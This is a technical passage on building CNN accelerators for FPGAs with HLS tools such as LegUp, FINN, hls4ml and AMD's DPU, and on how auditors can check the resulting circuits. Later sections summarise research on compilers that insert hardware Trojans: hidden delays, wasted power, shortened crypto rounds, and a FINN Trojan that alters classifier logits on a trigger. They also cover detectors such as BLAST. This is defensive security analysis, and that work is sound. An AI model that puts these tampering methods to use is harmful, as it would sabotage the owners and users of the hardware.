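Kim and colleagues tested it on VGG-16, which needs about 15 billion MACs per image. They stored its weights and activations in 8 bits, one for the sign and seven for the magnitude, so values range from −127 to 127. They also pruned the network, setting many of its weights to zero. After both changes, accuracy was within 2% of the original.

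Multiplying by a zero weight wastes a cycle. Because the weights are known in advance, software removes the zeros and stores each remaining weight with its position in the filter. The circuit uses the position to select the 16 pixels that the weight applies to. A three-by-three filter without zeros takes nine cycles for a block of 16 output values. A filter with zeros takes fewer, but at least four, because loading the image data for the next block takes four cycles. Skipping zeros can therefore speed up these filters by a factor of at most 2.25. The accelerator also processes four filters at once, so a filter with few remaining weights has to wait for the others.

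The four variants came from changes to the C code and the tool settings. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Variant | MACs per cycle | Clock | Peak rate, billion MACs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplying module, not optimized for speed | 16 | 55 MHz | 0.9 |
| Full design, not optimized for speed | 256 | 55 MHz | 14.1 |
| Full design, optimized | 256 | 150 MHz | 38.4 |
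| Two copies of the full design, optimized | 512 | 120 MHz | 61.4 |

Kim and colleagues made the optimized variants by giving LegUp a shorter clock period and turning on more optimization in Intel's tools. With two copies on the chip, the wiring became too congested for a faster clock, so doubling the multipliers raised the peak rate by only 60%.

The largest variant averaged 39.5 billion operations per second on the unpruned network, with a peak of 61 billion. The peak matches the table, so Kim and colleagues evidently count a MAC as one operation, though many papers count it as two. On the pruned network, the average was 53.3 billion and the peak 138 billion "effective" operations per second, which include the skipped ones. That peak is 2.25 times 61.4 billion, the limit that skipping allows. The average rose by only about a third, partly because deeper layers have more weights for each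 pixel and the circuit spends longer unpacking them.

These figures are out of date as a measure of what HLS can do. The fastest version of the design by Mousouliotis and Keramidas runs at 300 MHz on a chip with 360 DSPs and finishes VGG-16's convolutions in 126.5 milliseconds. By Kim's way of counting, that is about 121 billion MACs a second, more than twice the older accelerator's average, and the design doesn't skip zeros. The chips differ, so the gain isn't all due to better compilers.

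The newer design isn't bit-exact. PeleeNet, another of the test networks, had an accuracy of 68.11% in the 8-bit software version and 67.46% on the FPGA, a net difference of about 325 correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

Zero skipping can also slow an accelerator down. In *SkipLane*, Saboo and Verma (2026) describe an accelerator written directly in RTL that skipped zero pixels instead of zero weights. When half the pixels were zero, it took 2.7 times as long as with none, because the products for one output arrived at different times and the circuit kept rereading and rewriting partial sums in memory. Their redesign removed those rewrites. On a small digit classifier, it ran the first convolution 1.26 times as fast as a design without skipping, but the second only 0.87 times as fast.

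### Why the C code and the circuit are hard to match

The generated Verilog may be hard for an auditor to check by reading it next to the C. Kim and colleagues struggled even to predict which changes to the C would produce the hardware changes they wanted. Their function for fetching data and controlling the other units became a circuit with hundreds of states, and some of its signals had to reach so many places that they slowed it down. Splitting the function into two, one for convolution and one for pooling and borders, gave each part a simpler state machine.

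A script also edited the Verilog that LegUp produced for their chip. It moved the queues from memory blocks into LUTs, brought the data memories to the top level of the design, and gave reads and writes separate ports. According to LegUp's guide, users shouldn't modify the generated Verilog because the next run overwrites it, so the script has to be run again after each run. An auditor who has the C code but not the script can't reproduce the final file.

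Some developers still edit the generated RTL after synthesis. Bouaziz and colleagues apply small patches to it because C++ can't express some DSP settings. Their software tests each patch on a copy of the design and keeps it if the design still builds with the intended hardware blocks, uses fewer resources and roughly meets its timing.

They also measured how much the generated hardware can vary for the same calculation. A filter that sums 64 products used 64 DSPs whether they wrote it as ordinary HLS code or in a form that suited the DSPs. The ordinary version also needed 1,008 LUTs and 5,086 flip-flops, while the other needed 70 LUTs and no flip-flops. A small 8-bit layer took 28 DSPs in ordinary HLS code and 12 in hand-written RTL from FINN. Schulte and colleagues cite neural-network designs in which HLS performed as well as hand-written RTL, so the gap depends on the design. But it is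 large enough that a few hundred unexplained LUTs in an HLS circuit aren't evidence of tampering.

Tools can recover part of the connection between the C code and the circuit. Calagar, Brown and Anderson (2014) built a debugger for LegUp that shows the RTL for each C statement. It can run the software and the circuit side by side to find the first signal that differs.

More commonly, engineers use co-simulation, in which the tool runs the C program, feeds the same inputs to a simulation of the RTL and compares the outputs. *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* (2026) points out that the comparison starts from C code already rewritten for HLS, so it misses mistakes made in the rewriting. It also misses mistakes made when FINN or hls4ml generates the C++. If the code generator inserts a change, as in *FINN-Tro*, the change is in both the C++ and the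 RTL, so their outputs agree.

### Bugs in the compilers

HLS compilers also have bugs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz, Du and colleagues generated 6,700 random C programs, added random pragmas, ran them through four HLS compilers and compared the results with those of GCC, a standard software compiler. For 1,191 programs, at least one HLS compiler crashed or produced a circuit with the wrong output. Bambu, an open-source tool, failed on 918 programs, LegUp on 167, Xilinx's Vivado HLS on 83 and Intel's compiler on 26. Many failures had the same cause, and Bambu's count dropped to 17 after its developers fixed one bug. Herklotz and colleagues identified at least eight separate bugs but didn't have time to trace every failure.

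One bug in Vivado HLS lost a single bit. A program shifted a number right by one place, twice, and the circuit's answer was correct except for one high bit, which was 0 instead of 1. In an accumulator, losing such a bit would change a large sum but leave a small one unchanged. A bug in Bambu appeared only when the program incremented a variable unrelated to the result. An investigator who didn't know the history of these bugs could mistake either for a deliberate change.

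Newer versions of the compiler can add bugs as well as remove them. Some programs failed in the 2018 version of Vivado HLS, passed in the next one and failed again in the one after that. An owner who upgrades the compiler and rebuilds the accelerator should therefore repeat the tests, even if the C++ hasn't changed.

The failure rates are a poor guide to CNN accelerators because the test programs were deliberately strange, with many branches and few loops, while a convolution is mostly regular loops. The compiler versions also date from 2019 or earlier. The study shows that widely used tools could silently produce wrong circuits from valid code, but not how often this happens to a neural network.

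Some errors don't appear until the circuit runs on a chip. *FPGAgent* (2026) uses a language model to write HLS code, and some of its programs gave correct outputs in simulation but inconsistent ones on a real FPGA. The paper attributes the inconsistency mainly to arrays that behave differently once the compiler places them in on-chip memory, and to misuse of pragmas such as the one that runs functions in parallel. Simulation doesn't fully enforce the rules this pragma depends on.

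The tools that turn RTL into a netlist also have bugs. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 bugs, ten of them previously unknown. Co-simulation of the RTL can't catch these bugs because they arise later, during logic synthesis.

A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would rule out many such errors. Wickerson and Herklotz describe a prototype called Vericert. In early benchmarks, its circuits were within a factor of ten of LegUp's in speed and area, which is a serious drawback for an accelerator meant to be fast and small.

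### Weaknesses that optimization introduces

A compiler can also make a circuit less secure while working as intended. *Secure High-Level Synthesis* (Pundir, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor) notes that HLS tools optimize for area, power, time and throughput, and were not designed with security in mind. *Analyzing Security Vulnerabilities Induced by High-level Synthesis* (Pundir, Aftabjahani and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence of vulnerabilities that appear only in the translation from C to RTL.

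High-level synthesis can undo a security protection written into the C code, and the clearest examples come from cryptography. An attacker can learn a secret key by measuring a chip's power consumption. Masking prevents this by splitting each secret value into random shares and never combining them during the calculation. In C, the order of operations keeps the shares apart. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) describes how the compiler can regroup the operations so that shares are combined. The result is still correct, so comparing outputs doesn't reveal the problem. One of the optimizations responsible, expression balancing, also turns a long chain of additions into a faster tree, which designers want for an unrolled convolution. For some data types it is on by default and the designer can't avoid it.

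Such a problem is hard to find in the RTL because the generated code is complex, according to *Security and Reliability Evaluation of Countermeasures implemented using High-Level Synthesis* (2023). For a CNN accelerator, the risk is greatest where the owner has added protection in C. For example, the owner might compute the logits twice and compare the results to detect faults. Compilers routinely merge identical calculations, and if they merge these, the circuit compares one result with itself and the check always passes.

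## Mapping the layers onto the chip

Before an HLS compiler can turn C++ into a circuit, the designer has to decide whether the C++ should describe a separate circuit for every layer of the network or one general engine that all the layers share. This choice affects the accelerator's speed and size, how easily the owner can change the network later, and how much the people who make the hardware can learn about the network.

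### A circuit for each layer or an engine for all of them

In a dataflow accelerator, every layer has its own circuit, and each circuit streams its output to the next. A layer starts as soon as the one before it produces its first values, so all the layers can work at the same time. FINN and hls4ml generate dataflow accelerators.

An overlay accelerator has one engine, built as a circuit on the FPGA, that runs the layers in turn. The engine takes its instructions and weights from memory, much as a processor does. A widely used example is AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), which comes with the company's Vitis AI software. *DPUConfig* (Patras, Lalis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The Vitis AI compiler converts a trained network to 8-bit integers and translates it into instructions for a DPU of a particular size. The board's processor starts the DPU, which fetches the instructions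 from external memory. The largest version handles 8 pixels, 16 input channels and 16 output channels at once, so it performs 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 MACs per cycle, while the smallest performs 256.

Blott and colleagues compared the chip area needed by the two designs, both of which their version of FINN could generate. A dataflow accelerator needs room for all its layers together, while a shared engine needs room only for the most demanding layer. One of their test networks, a pruned version of the image classifier DoReFa-Net, has about 60 million weights. Even at one bit each, these would take up 7.5 megabytes, about twelve times the BRAM on the PYNQ-Z1. The network could still run on that board because a shared engine can load weights from external memory.

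A general engine also has some overhead. The unit that moves the filter window across the image took 426 LUTs in a dataflow design, but 1,050 LUTs and 15 DSPs in the shared engine, where the window's dimensions change from layer to layer.

Blott and colleagues expected the two designs to be equally fast if they had the same number of multipliers and kept them equally busy. A shared engine is harder to keep busy. On the PYNQ-Z1, a dataflow accelerator for CIFAR-10 images reached 99% of its predicted speed. DoReFa-Net on the shared engine reached only 48%, because the processor had to rearrange data in memory between some of the layers. The DPU is also hard to keep busy with light networks. Patras and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 used only 17.1% of the largest DPU's capacity. Moving from the smallest DPU to the largest, which has eight times as many multipliers, sped up MobileNetV2 by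 a factor of 2.6 and the much heavier ResNet-152 by a factor of 5.8.

Dataflow designs can also use very narrow numbers. The DPU is restricted to 8-bit integers, which *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025) lists as a drawback, so a binary network would gain nothing from its one-bit weights there. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* reports that a binary FINN design processes 12.3 million handwritten digits a second. It rates the DPU's peak speed below that of custom designs but gives no figure for the DPU, so the size of the gap is unclear.

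In *Evaluating Four FPGA-accelerated Space Use Cases based on Neural Network Algorithms*, Antunes, Al Hafiz and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on one board, though for different networks. Two networks ran 24 and 34 times as fast on a DPU as on the board's ARM processor. Two of the circuits they made with HLS were slower than the processor, but this is little evidence about the speed of dataflow designs in general, because they used no pragmas to make the circuits faster. They used HLS because the DPU didn't support some layers in these networks, such as three-dimensional convolutions. They also tried FINN, but it couldn't convert the networks either.

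A DPU is much easier to update than an accelerator built with FINN or hls4ml. The owner can compile a new network for a DPU in minutes without changing the circuit, whereas FINN and hls4ml have to generate a new circuit for each new network. In a test by Schulte and colleagues, the HLS step alone took seven hours for a quantized ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Splitting the network and synthesizing the parts in parallel cut this to three hours.

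Some newer tools combine the two approaches. According to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)*, FINN and hls4ml handle deep networks poorly because every added layer takes up more of the chip. The paper describes cgra4ml, an open-source tool that generates an array of processing elements and reuses it for every layer, which makes room for networks as large as the 50-layer ResNet-50.

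### What an insider can know

To generate a dataflow accelerator, the compiler needs the order, size and bit width of every layer, and usually the weights. Someone who controls the compiler, or who handles the C++ it generates, can therefore find the circuit that produces the logits and alter only that one, as in *FINN-Tro*. The files may identify the classes only by number, so they might have to work out which number stands for a given class, such as "truck".

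The maker of an overlay engine doesn't need to see the network, which may not exist yet. Antunes and colleagues' DPU used one file for the circuit and another for the compiled network. A malicious change to the engine would have to work with any network, or recognize its target from the data passing through the engine. This is harder but possible. Ahmed and colleagues cite an altered DPU that intercepts selected weights as it loads them. The person who compiles the network knows the whole network but doesn't control the circuit.

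An overlay therefore lets the network's owner keep it secret from the hardware supplier. With a dataflow accelerator, the owner has to run the compiler in-house or trust whoever runs it.

### From a trained model to a FINN accelerator

FINN starts with a network trained in Brevitas, an add-on that simulates quantization in the PyTorch training software. Brevitas exports the network as a graph in a version of ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. Each node in the graph is an operation, and the connections between nodes carry the data.

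Standard ONNX has no integers narrower than 8 bits. According to *Internals* in the FINN compiler's documentation, FINN stores even a one-bit weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with an annotation giving its true width. The compiler packs the weight into a single bit only later. An auditor who compares two graphs should therefore compare the annotations as well as the weights.

FINN then rewrites the graph step by step, in the order given in its *Network Preparation*. The first major step, streamlining, removes the floating-point scales by moving them through the graph and merging them into the thresholds. Thresholding never reverses the order of two values, so taking the maximum before or after it gives the same result. Blott and colleagues therefore move max pooling to after the thresholds, where it compares values of only a few bits.

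Next, FINN replaces the operations with hardware layers. A convolution becomes two units. The first, a sliding-window unit, collects all the values under the filter at one position and sends them on as a list. For a three-by-three filter, it needs to store only four rows of the image at a time, three for the filter and one for incoming data. The second, a matrix-vector-activation unit (MVAU), multiplies the list by a matrix of all the filters' weights and applies the thresholds. A fully connected layer needs only an MVAU. Operations that FINN can't convert stay outside the accelerator.

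In the specialization step, FINN chooses between a C++ version and an RTL version of each hardware layer, using RTL by default if a suitable block is available. The RTL version of the MVAU supports signed numbers of 2 to 8 bits, so a binary network has to use the C++ version. Users can set a preference for each layer in a configuration file.

*On the RTL Implementation of FINN Matrix Vector Compute Unit* (Alam, Gregg and colleagues, 2022) compares the C++ and RTL versions for the PYNQ-Z1's chip. The RTL version used far fewer LUTs for small units but up to about 15% more for large ones. With 16 filters in parallel, 16 multiplications per filter and 4-bit numbers, the C++ version used 7,528 LUTs and the RTL version used 7,572. The C++ version always used more flip-flops and took at least ten times as long to synthesize.

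The RTL version may also be easier to audit. FINN takes the block from its library and fills in only a wrapper file with the layer's settings, so an auditor can compare the block with the published copy. With the C++ version, the HLS compiler generates new RTL for each layer.

FINN's *Hardware Build and Deployment* describes the remaining steps. FINN runs the HLS compiler on each C++ layer and adds connecting hardware: queues between layers, converters between neighbouring layers with different data widths, and engines that move data to and from external memory. It then connects the blocks and uses the vendor's tool to produce the bitstream. FINN also generates a Python driver, which packs the images for the accelerator and unpacks the results. The user copies the driver to the board with the bitstream. Someone who altered the driver could change the results without modifying the circuit.

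### Folding one layer

An MVAU rarely has enough multipliers to process a whole matrix at once, so folding spreads the work over several clock cycles. The MVAU contains $P$ processing elements, each of which works on one filter at a time. Each processing element has $S$ lanes, and each lane multiplies one input by one weight per cycle.

Alam and colleagues explain this with a four-by-four matrix and two processing elements with two lanes each. In the first cycle, the unit multiplies the first two inputs by weights from the first two rows of the matrix. In the second, it multiplies the other two inputs by the remaining weights in those rows, which completes two outputs. It then goes through the same four inputs again for the last two rows, so the calculation takes four cycles instead of one.

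For a convolution, the unit repeats this at every output position. Ignoring the few cycles it takes to fill the pipeline, the time per image is

$$\text{cycles} = \text{positions} \times \frac{\text{inputs}}{S} \times \frac{\text{outputs}}{P}.$$

The second convolution of the CIFAR-10 network has 28 × 28 = 784 output positions. At each one, it combines 576 inputs into 64 outputs. With 32 processing elements and 32 lanes in each, this takes

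$$784 \times \frac{576}{32} \times \frac{64}{32} = 784 \times 18 \times 2 = 28{,}224$$

cycles. At 100 MHz, the layer can process about 3,500 images a second. With only one processing element and one lane, which is where FINN starts by default, it would take 28.9 million cycles per image and process about 3.5 images a second.

$P$ must divide the number of outputs and $S$ must divide the number of inputs, so the designer often has to double the size of a unit to make it any faster.

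### Why the slowest layer sets the rate

In a dataflow accelerator, a layer that can't accept more data turns off a "ready" signal to the layer before it, which then has to wait. Queues between the layers smooth out short bursts, but if one layer is always slower than the rest, the queue in front of it fills up and the earlier layers slow to its pace. Later layers also have to wait, because they receive data only as fast as the slow layer produces it.

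The table shows one way to fold the CIFAR-10 network so that most of its layers take a similar amount of time.

| Layer | Output positions | Inputs × outputs | Lanes × processing elements | Cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 900 | 27 × 64 | 3 × 32 | 16,200 |
| Convolution 2 | 784 | 576 × 64 | 32 × 32 | 28,224 |
| Convolution 3 | 144 | 576 × 128 | 32 × 16 | 20,736 |
| Convolution 4 | 100 | 1,152 × 128 | 32 × 16 | 28,800 |
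| Convolution 5 | 9 | 1,152 × 256 | 32 × 4 | 20,736 |
| Convolution 6 | 1 | 2,304 × 256 | 32 × 1 | 18,432 |
| Fully connected 1 | 1 | 256 × 512 | 8 × 1 | 16,384 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1 | 512 × 512 | 16 × 1 | 16,384 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1 | 512 × 10 | 1 × 1 | 5,120 |

The fourth convolution is the slowest and limits the accelerator to one image every 28,800 cycles, or about 3,470 images a second at 100 MHz. Doubling the multipliers in only the second convolution wouldn't raise the rate, and doubling them in only the fourth would raise it by just 2%, because the second would then be the slowest.

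This design has 2,329 lanes. A shared engine with 2,048 lanes that were never idle would take about 29,000 cycles for the network's 59.5 million MACs, almost as fast as this design. Blott and colleagues therefore expected the two designs to perform equally well.

Their software balances the layers automatically by starting with the smallest possible version of each layer, then repeatedly widening the slowest one until the available area is used up. On the PYNQ-Z1, their accelerator for this network performed 341 billion operations a second, counting each MAC as two, or about 2,870 images a second. Ahmed and colleagues' clean accelerator processed 1,995 images a second at the same clock rate, so its slowest stage must have taken about 50,000 cycles per image.

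Balancing always leaves some idle time, which an attacker could use. In the table, the last fully connected layer, which produces the logits, works for 5,120 cycles and then waits for more than 23,000. An attacker could add thousands of cycles of work to this layer without reducing the number of images processed per second. Each image would take slightly longer to pass through, but a test that measured only the rate wouldn't detect the change.

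### From a trained model to an hls4ml accelerator

hls4ml has a similar chain of steps. Schulte and colleagues divide it into front ends, an internal representation, optimizers and back ends. A front end reads a network from Keras, PyTorch or ONNX and collects the settings and weights of each layer. hls4ml stores these in an internal graph that looks the same whichever software trained the network.

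Optimizers then rewrite the graph. One of them merges batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, into that layer's weights, provided that neither is quantized. The merged weights differ from those in the trained model even without tampering, so an auditor has to repeat the merge before comparing the two.

Finally, a back end fills in hand-optimized C++ templates for a particular HLS compiler, such as one from AMD, Intel or Siemens. It also generates the project's scripts and test programs.

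Users can add their own layers to hls4ml through an extension interface. Schulte and colleagues note that users could also use this interface to replace the C++ for a layer that hls4ml already supports. This is useful for optimization, but an auditor who checks only the official templates could miss code that ends up in the circuit.

Instead of processing elements and lanes, hls4ml has a reuse factor, $RF$. For a layer with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, the number of multiplications per cycle is at most

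$$\frac{M \times N}{RF}.$$

The second convolution has 64 × 576 weights, so a reuse factor of 36 gives 1,024 parallel multiplications, as in the FINN example. If the layer handles one output position at a time, at 36 cycles each, it again needs 784 × 36 = 28,224 cycles per image.

What the reuse factor does to the circuit depends on which of three strategies the user chooses for the layer.

The Latency strategy, which suits small, fast networks, builds the weights into the multipliers, so the HLS compiler can simplify each multiplication for its weight. It removes multiplications by zero, and it can replace a multiplication by 5 with a two-place shift and an addition. A higher reuse factor makes the layer slower but may not make it smaller, because a circuit simplified for one weight can't easily serve another.

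The Resource strategy stores the weights in BRAM and uses general multipliers. In each cycle, the circuit reads the next group of weights and multiplies them by the matching inputs. Doubling the reuse factor roughly halves the number of multipliers, so this strategy works better for large layers, although an input usually takes longer to pass through.

The Distributed Arithmetic strategy replaces the whole matrix multiplication with a network of shifts and additions. A separate program looks for sums that several outputs share, so the circuit calculates them only once. The circuit stays bit-exact and needs no DSPs, but the strategy generally works only with a reuse factor of 1.

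Schulte and colleagues compared two of the strategies on a CNN that recognizes house numbers. At 93.9% accuracy, the Latency version used 58 DSPs and about 69,000 LUTs, while the Distributed Arithmetic version used no DSPs and about 53,000 LUTs. Both could accept a new image every 1,029 cycles. The Latency strategy failed on a small digit classifier with a fully connected layer of 128 outputs because the HLS compiler couldn't unroll the layer. With Distributed Arithmetic, the same classifier took two clock cycles and used 9,671 LUTs.

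### Where the weights are stored

The design and settings also determine whether the weights are built into the logic, stored in on-chip memory, or loaded from external memory while the accelerator runs. A tamperer would change a different file in each case.

| Location of the weights | Tools and settings | File a tamperer would have to change | Can the owner replace the weights without rebuilding the circuit? | Can the owner read them back and check them? |
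|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired into logic | FINN's embedded mode; hls4ml's Latency and Distributed Arithmetic strategies | The generated C++, or any later file down to the bitstream | No | Not as a list of weights; the owner can compare the configuration with a clean copy or test the outputs |
| On-chip memory | FINN's decoupled mode; hls4ml's Resource strategy | The file of memory contents or the generated C++, or any later file down to the bitstream | Only if the design includes a way to write to the memory | Yes, if the design or the chip's settings allow it |
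| External memory | FINN's external mode; the DPU | The weight file or the compiled network | Yes | Yes, in the file and usually in the memory |

FINN's *Memory Modes* describes three settings for the FINN compiler. In embedded mode, FINN writes the weights into a C++ header file, and the HLS compiler builds them into the circuit. The HLS compiler may put a large table of constants in a memory block. But if it turns the weights into logic, they no longer exist as separate numbers, and a zero weight may leave nothing behind. An owner who read back the chip's configuration would then get the contents of truth tables and couldn't easily recover the weights from them.

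By default, FINN uses decoupled mode, which keeps the weights in their own memories and streams them to the MVAU. FINN saves the weights in data files, and their values become the initial memory contents in the bitstream. Someone who edited one of these files before the final build could alter the network without changing its C++ or arithmetic circuits.

To check the stored weights, the owner needs to know the folding. FINN gives each processing element its own memory, and each word holds one weight for every lane. Alam and colleagues give the number of words as

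$$\frac{K^2 \times C_{\text{in}} \times C_{\text{out}}}{S \times P},$$

where $K$ is the width of the filter and $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. With 32 lanes and 32 processing elements, the second convolution has 32 memories of 36 words each. With 16 processing elements, it has 16 memories of 72 words. The weights are the same but their arrangement is different, so comparing the raw memory contents of two builds could raise a false alarm.

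The designer can also make these memories writable while the accelerator runs. The owner can then install retrained weights without a new bitstream, as long as the layers keep their sizes and the new values fit the existing bit widths. But any program with access to the write connection can also change the weights. The bitstream on the memory card would still match its clean copy, so the owner would have to check the weights in the running chip to detect the change. The owner can do this through the same connection if it allows reading.

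In external mode, which is still experimental, the accelerator loads the weights from the board's main memory. FINN's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends this for weights that don't fit on the chip or that the owner wants to change without a new bitstream. FINN puts these weights in a separate folder next to the bitstream. Antunes and colleagues kept weights on the chip wherever they could, but one of their networks had about 915,000 parameters in 32-bit floating point, or 3.7 megabytes, so they had to move its weights to external memory.

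With external weights, the owner can compare the file with a trusted copy before loading it, but another program might still be able to change the weights in memory afterwards. A DPU's instructions are also at risk. AMD's *Hardware Architecture*, which describes a DPU for newer Versal chips, shows that the same external memory holds the network's instructions, input images and results. Someone with access to that memory could change which operations the engine performs or overwrite its results.

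Some stored numbers other than the weights also affect the result. FINN's thresholds can be wired in or kept in on-chip memory, and their location is set separately from that of the weights. hls4ml stores functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, as tables that it fills in when it builds the design. Changing a threshold or table entry can alter a layer's output even when every weight is correct, so an owner who checks the weights has to check these values too.

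## When the compiler inserts the change

An owner can check the trained model, the weights and every line of source code and still get a tampered circuit if one of the tools that translate them inserts a change. An altered HLS compiler inserts it while translating clean C++ into RTL. An altered copy of FINN or hls4ml inserts it earlier, while translating a clean network into C++, and a clean HLS compiler then turns that C++ into hardware. Researchers have built working examples with an HLS compiler and with FINN. A check that catches one of these changes can easily miss the other.

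### An HLS compiler with hidden options

Pilato, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis*, altered Bambu, an open-source HLS compiler. They added steps that run after scheduling and binding, which determine which hardware will be idle in each cycle. Command-line options left out of the tool's help menu switch these steps on. They assumed the attacker was a rogue developer who slips the change into a regular update for particular customers. Everyone else would still have a clean copy, so the alteration could go unnoticed for a long time.

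The first addition slows the circuit down but leaves its results correct. The altered compiler adds empty states to the state machine, and a counter activates them after 65,536 runs. The nine-pass convolution loop took 28 cycles as written, and one empty cycle in its body would raise the total to 37. Pilato and colleagues added up to 16 empty states to small benchmark programs, which slowed the programs by as much as 17% and made the circuits less than 1% larger.

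The second addition wastes energy. In cycles when an adder or multiplier is idle, the circuit feeds it inverted values to flip as many bits as possible, then discards the result. Altering no more than four units per circuit raised one program's power consumption by over 20%. The change could waste little energy in programs made mostly of simple logic operations. A binary CNN, which has no multipliers, would probably be a poor target for the same reason, even though folding leaves some of its layers idle most of the time.

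The third addition weakens cryptography. Encryption and hashing algorithms repeat a scrambling step, called a round, a fixed number of times, and fewer rounds make them easier to break. After a particular sequence of four inputs, the altered circuits ran 7 rounds of the AES-128 cipher instead of 10, or 18 rounds of the SHA-256 hash instead of 64. The compiler can't easily find the round counter, so the attack needs the block's designer to be an accomplice and mark it. A similar change in a CNN would make a convolution stop before it had added all its products.

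Of the three, only the weakened cryptography changes the circuit's output, and random test inputs never triggered it, so every circuit produced correct results in simulation. Formal equivalence checkers, which are tools for proving that two descriptions compute the same function, ignore timing when they compare C with RTL, because HLS is supposed to change the timing. They would therefore miss the delay and the wasted energy. Code coverage, which flags lines of RTL that no test has run, exposed the simplest version of the delay. Another version passes through an empty state once in every normal run, so coverage does not flag it. This adds one cycle per run, which an owner would notice only by knowing the exact expected cycle count.

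Pilato and colleagues also tested whether logic synthesis, the next step in the chain, is as exposed. They made two malicious changes to a tiny state machine, of the kind a synthesis tool could make, and a commercial equivalence checker found both when it compared the RTL with the netlist. The checker could use the states and transitions in the RTL for this comparison, but C code has neither. Later checks use the RTL as the golden reference, so they accept any change that is already in it.

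These experiments targeted custom chips, where a malicious circuit is permanent. The owner of an FPGA can remove one by loading a new bitstream, but only if a clean compiler produced that bitstream. None of the test programs was a CNN, and Pilato and colleagues measured the effects in simulation and synthesis, not on finished chips. Their results are good evidence that an HLS compiler can make such changes, but weaker evidence of how large the effects would be in an accelerator.

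### Looking for the additions in the RTL

In response, *BLAST* (Abderehman, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for all three additions. Abderehman's doctoral thesis, *Reverse Engineering of High-Level Synthesis and its Applications* (2022), describes it in detail. The detector needs only the C code and the RTL, with no scheduling report or other information from the suspect compiler.

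BLAST first rebuilds a C-like program from the RTL by working out which values move into which registers in each state. During this step it looks for wasted energy. The sign is a register that the circuit overwrites with the inverse of its value and that feeds an idle unit whose result is never used.

To find delays and shortened loops, BLAST lists the paths that execution can take through the original C and through the rebuilt program. It then uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to show that matching paths are equivalent. A Trojan's trigger splits one path into two. For example, a loop might always run 64 times in the C code, while the altered circuit runs it 32 times when the trigger is on and 64 times when it is off. The conditions for the two new paths together cover the condition for the old one, and BLAST reports the split. Because BLAST checks all the paths,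 nobody has to guess an input that sets off the Trojan.

Abderehman tested 20 altered designs made from 11 programs, and BLAST flagged every one. Detection took from less than a tenth of a second to about 13 minutes. Ten of the designs wasted energy, nine had added delays and only one had a shortened loop, in a 19-line program that adds arrays. The two encryption programs were tested only with the energy-wasting attack. Pilato's altered Bambu wasn't available online, so Abderehman edited RTL from Vivado HLS by hand and left out the circuits that would normally produce the trigger signal.

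BLAST can also raise false alarms, because an unaltered compiler sometimes splits a path during scheduling. An engineer then has to inspect the conditions by hand. The published results cover only altered designs, so they don't show how often clean designs would trigger false alarms.

A more serious problem for CNN accelerators is that BLAST misses delays and shortened loops when the compiler has applied dataflow optimization, which runs parts of a program in parallel, like the layers of a dataflow accelerator. FINN runs the HLS compiler on each C++ layer separately, so someone could still try BLAST on one layer at a time. Even then, a convolution would be a demanding test, because BLAST unrolls every loop before comparing the paths, and its equivalence checker has been shown to work only on small and medium-sized programs.

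*Revisiting Black-Hat HLS* (Rathor and Sengupta, 2024) presents a lighter method that addresses only the wasted energy. It finds the fake operations using scheduling information from the HLS tool, which is simpler but requires trusting a report from the tool under suspicion. A more careful attacker could leave the fake operations out of that report, and the owner would then also have to check it against the RTL.

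### An altered copy of FINN

BLAST would not help if the change were already in the C++, because the C++ and the RTL would agree. Ahmed and colleagues put their Trojan in the C++. They assumed an attacker who can modify FINN's software, either as a member of the development team or by compromising part of the supply chain, but who never sees the user's model or training data.

The attacker doesn't need them, because every classifier that FINN builds in the usual way ends with an MVAU that produces the logits, followed by a small block, called Label Select, that picks the highest. The altered compiler recognizes this last MVAU and generates extra C++ for it. In the finished circuit, the MVAU still computes the correct logits, but it holds them in an internal queue until it has the whole set, and may change some before passing them on. Its external connections look unchanged.

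The trigger is a counter of processed images. The periodic trigger activates the Trojan on every fifth image, and the persistent trigger activates it on the fifth image and every image after that. The payload adds 255 to the logit of class 3, subtracts 255 from it, or swaps the logits of two classes. Combining the two triggers with the three payloads gives six variants.

Ahmed and colleagues built all six for two binary networks, the CIFAR-10 CNN and a small fully connected network for MNIST handwritten digits, and ran them on a PYNQ-Z1. Without a Trojan, the CNN was 84.19% accurate and the digit network was 92.96% accurate.

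| Change to the logits | CIFAR-10, every fifth image | CIFAR-10, from the fifth image on | MNIST, every fifth image | MNIST, from the fifth image on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 255 to class 3 | 69.80% | 10.00% | 76.20% | 10.12% |
| Swap two classes | 81.38% | 68.97% | 89.67% | 74.74% |
| Subtract 255 from class 3 | 83.29% | 78.84% | 91.43% | 84.33% |

The figures fit the description of the Trojan. A classifier that always answers "class 3" is right on one CIFAR-10 image in ten, which gives the 10.00% in the table. If the Trojan forces that answer on every fifth image and leaves the rest alone, the expected accuracy is

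$$0.8 \times 84.19\% + 0.2 \times 10\% \approx 69.4\%.$$

The measured value was 69.80%, which differs from the prediction by about 45 images out of 10,000. The prediction assumes that the images the Trojan affects are typical of the whole set, so a small gap is unsurprising. For the digit network, the same calculation gives 76.4%, slightly above the measured 76.20%.

The periodic swap alters a fifth of the images, so it should reduce accuracy about a fifth as much as the persistent swap, which alters nearly all of them. The persistent swap lowered the CNN's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, a fifth of which is 3.0, and the periodic swap lowered it by 2.8. Subtraction does the least damage because it only stops the network from predicting class 3, which is "cat" in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering. The network no longer recognizes cats, but it can now correctly classify some images that it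 used to misclassify as cats.

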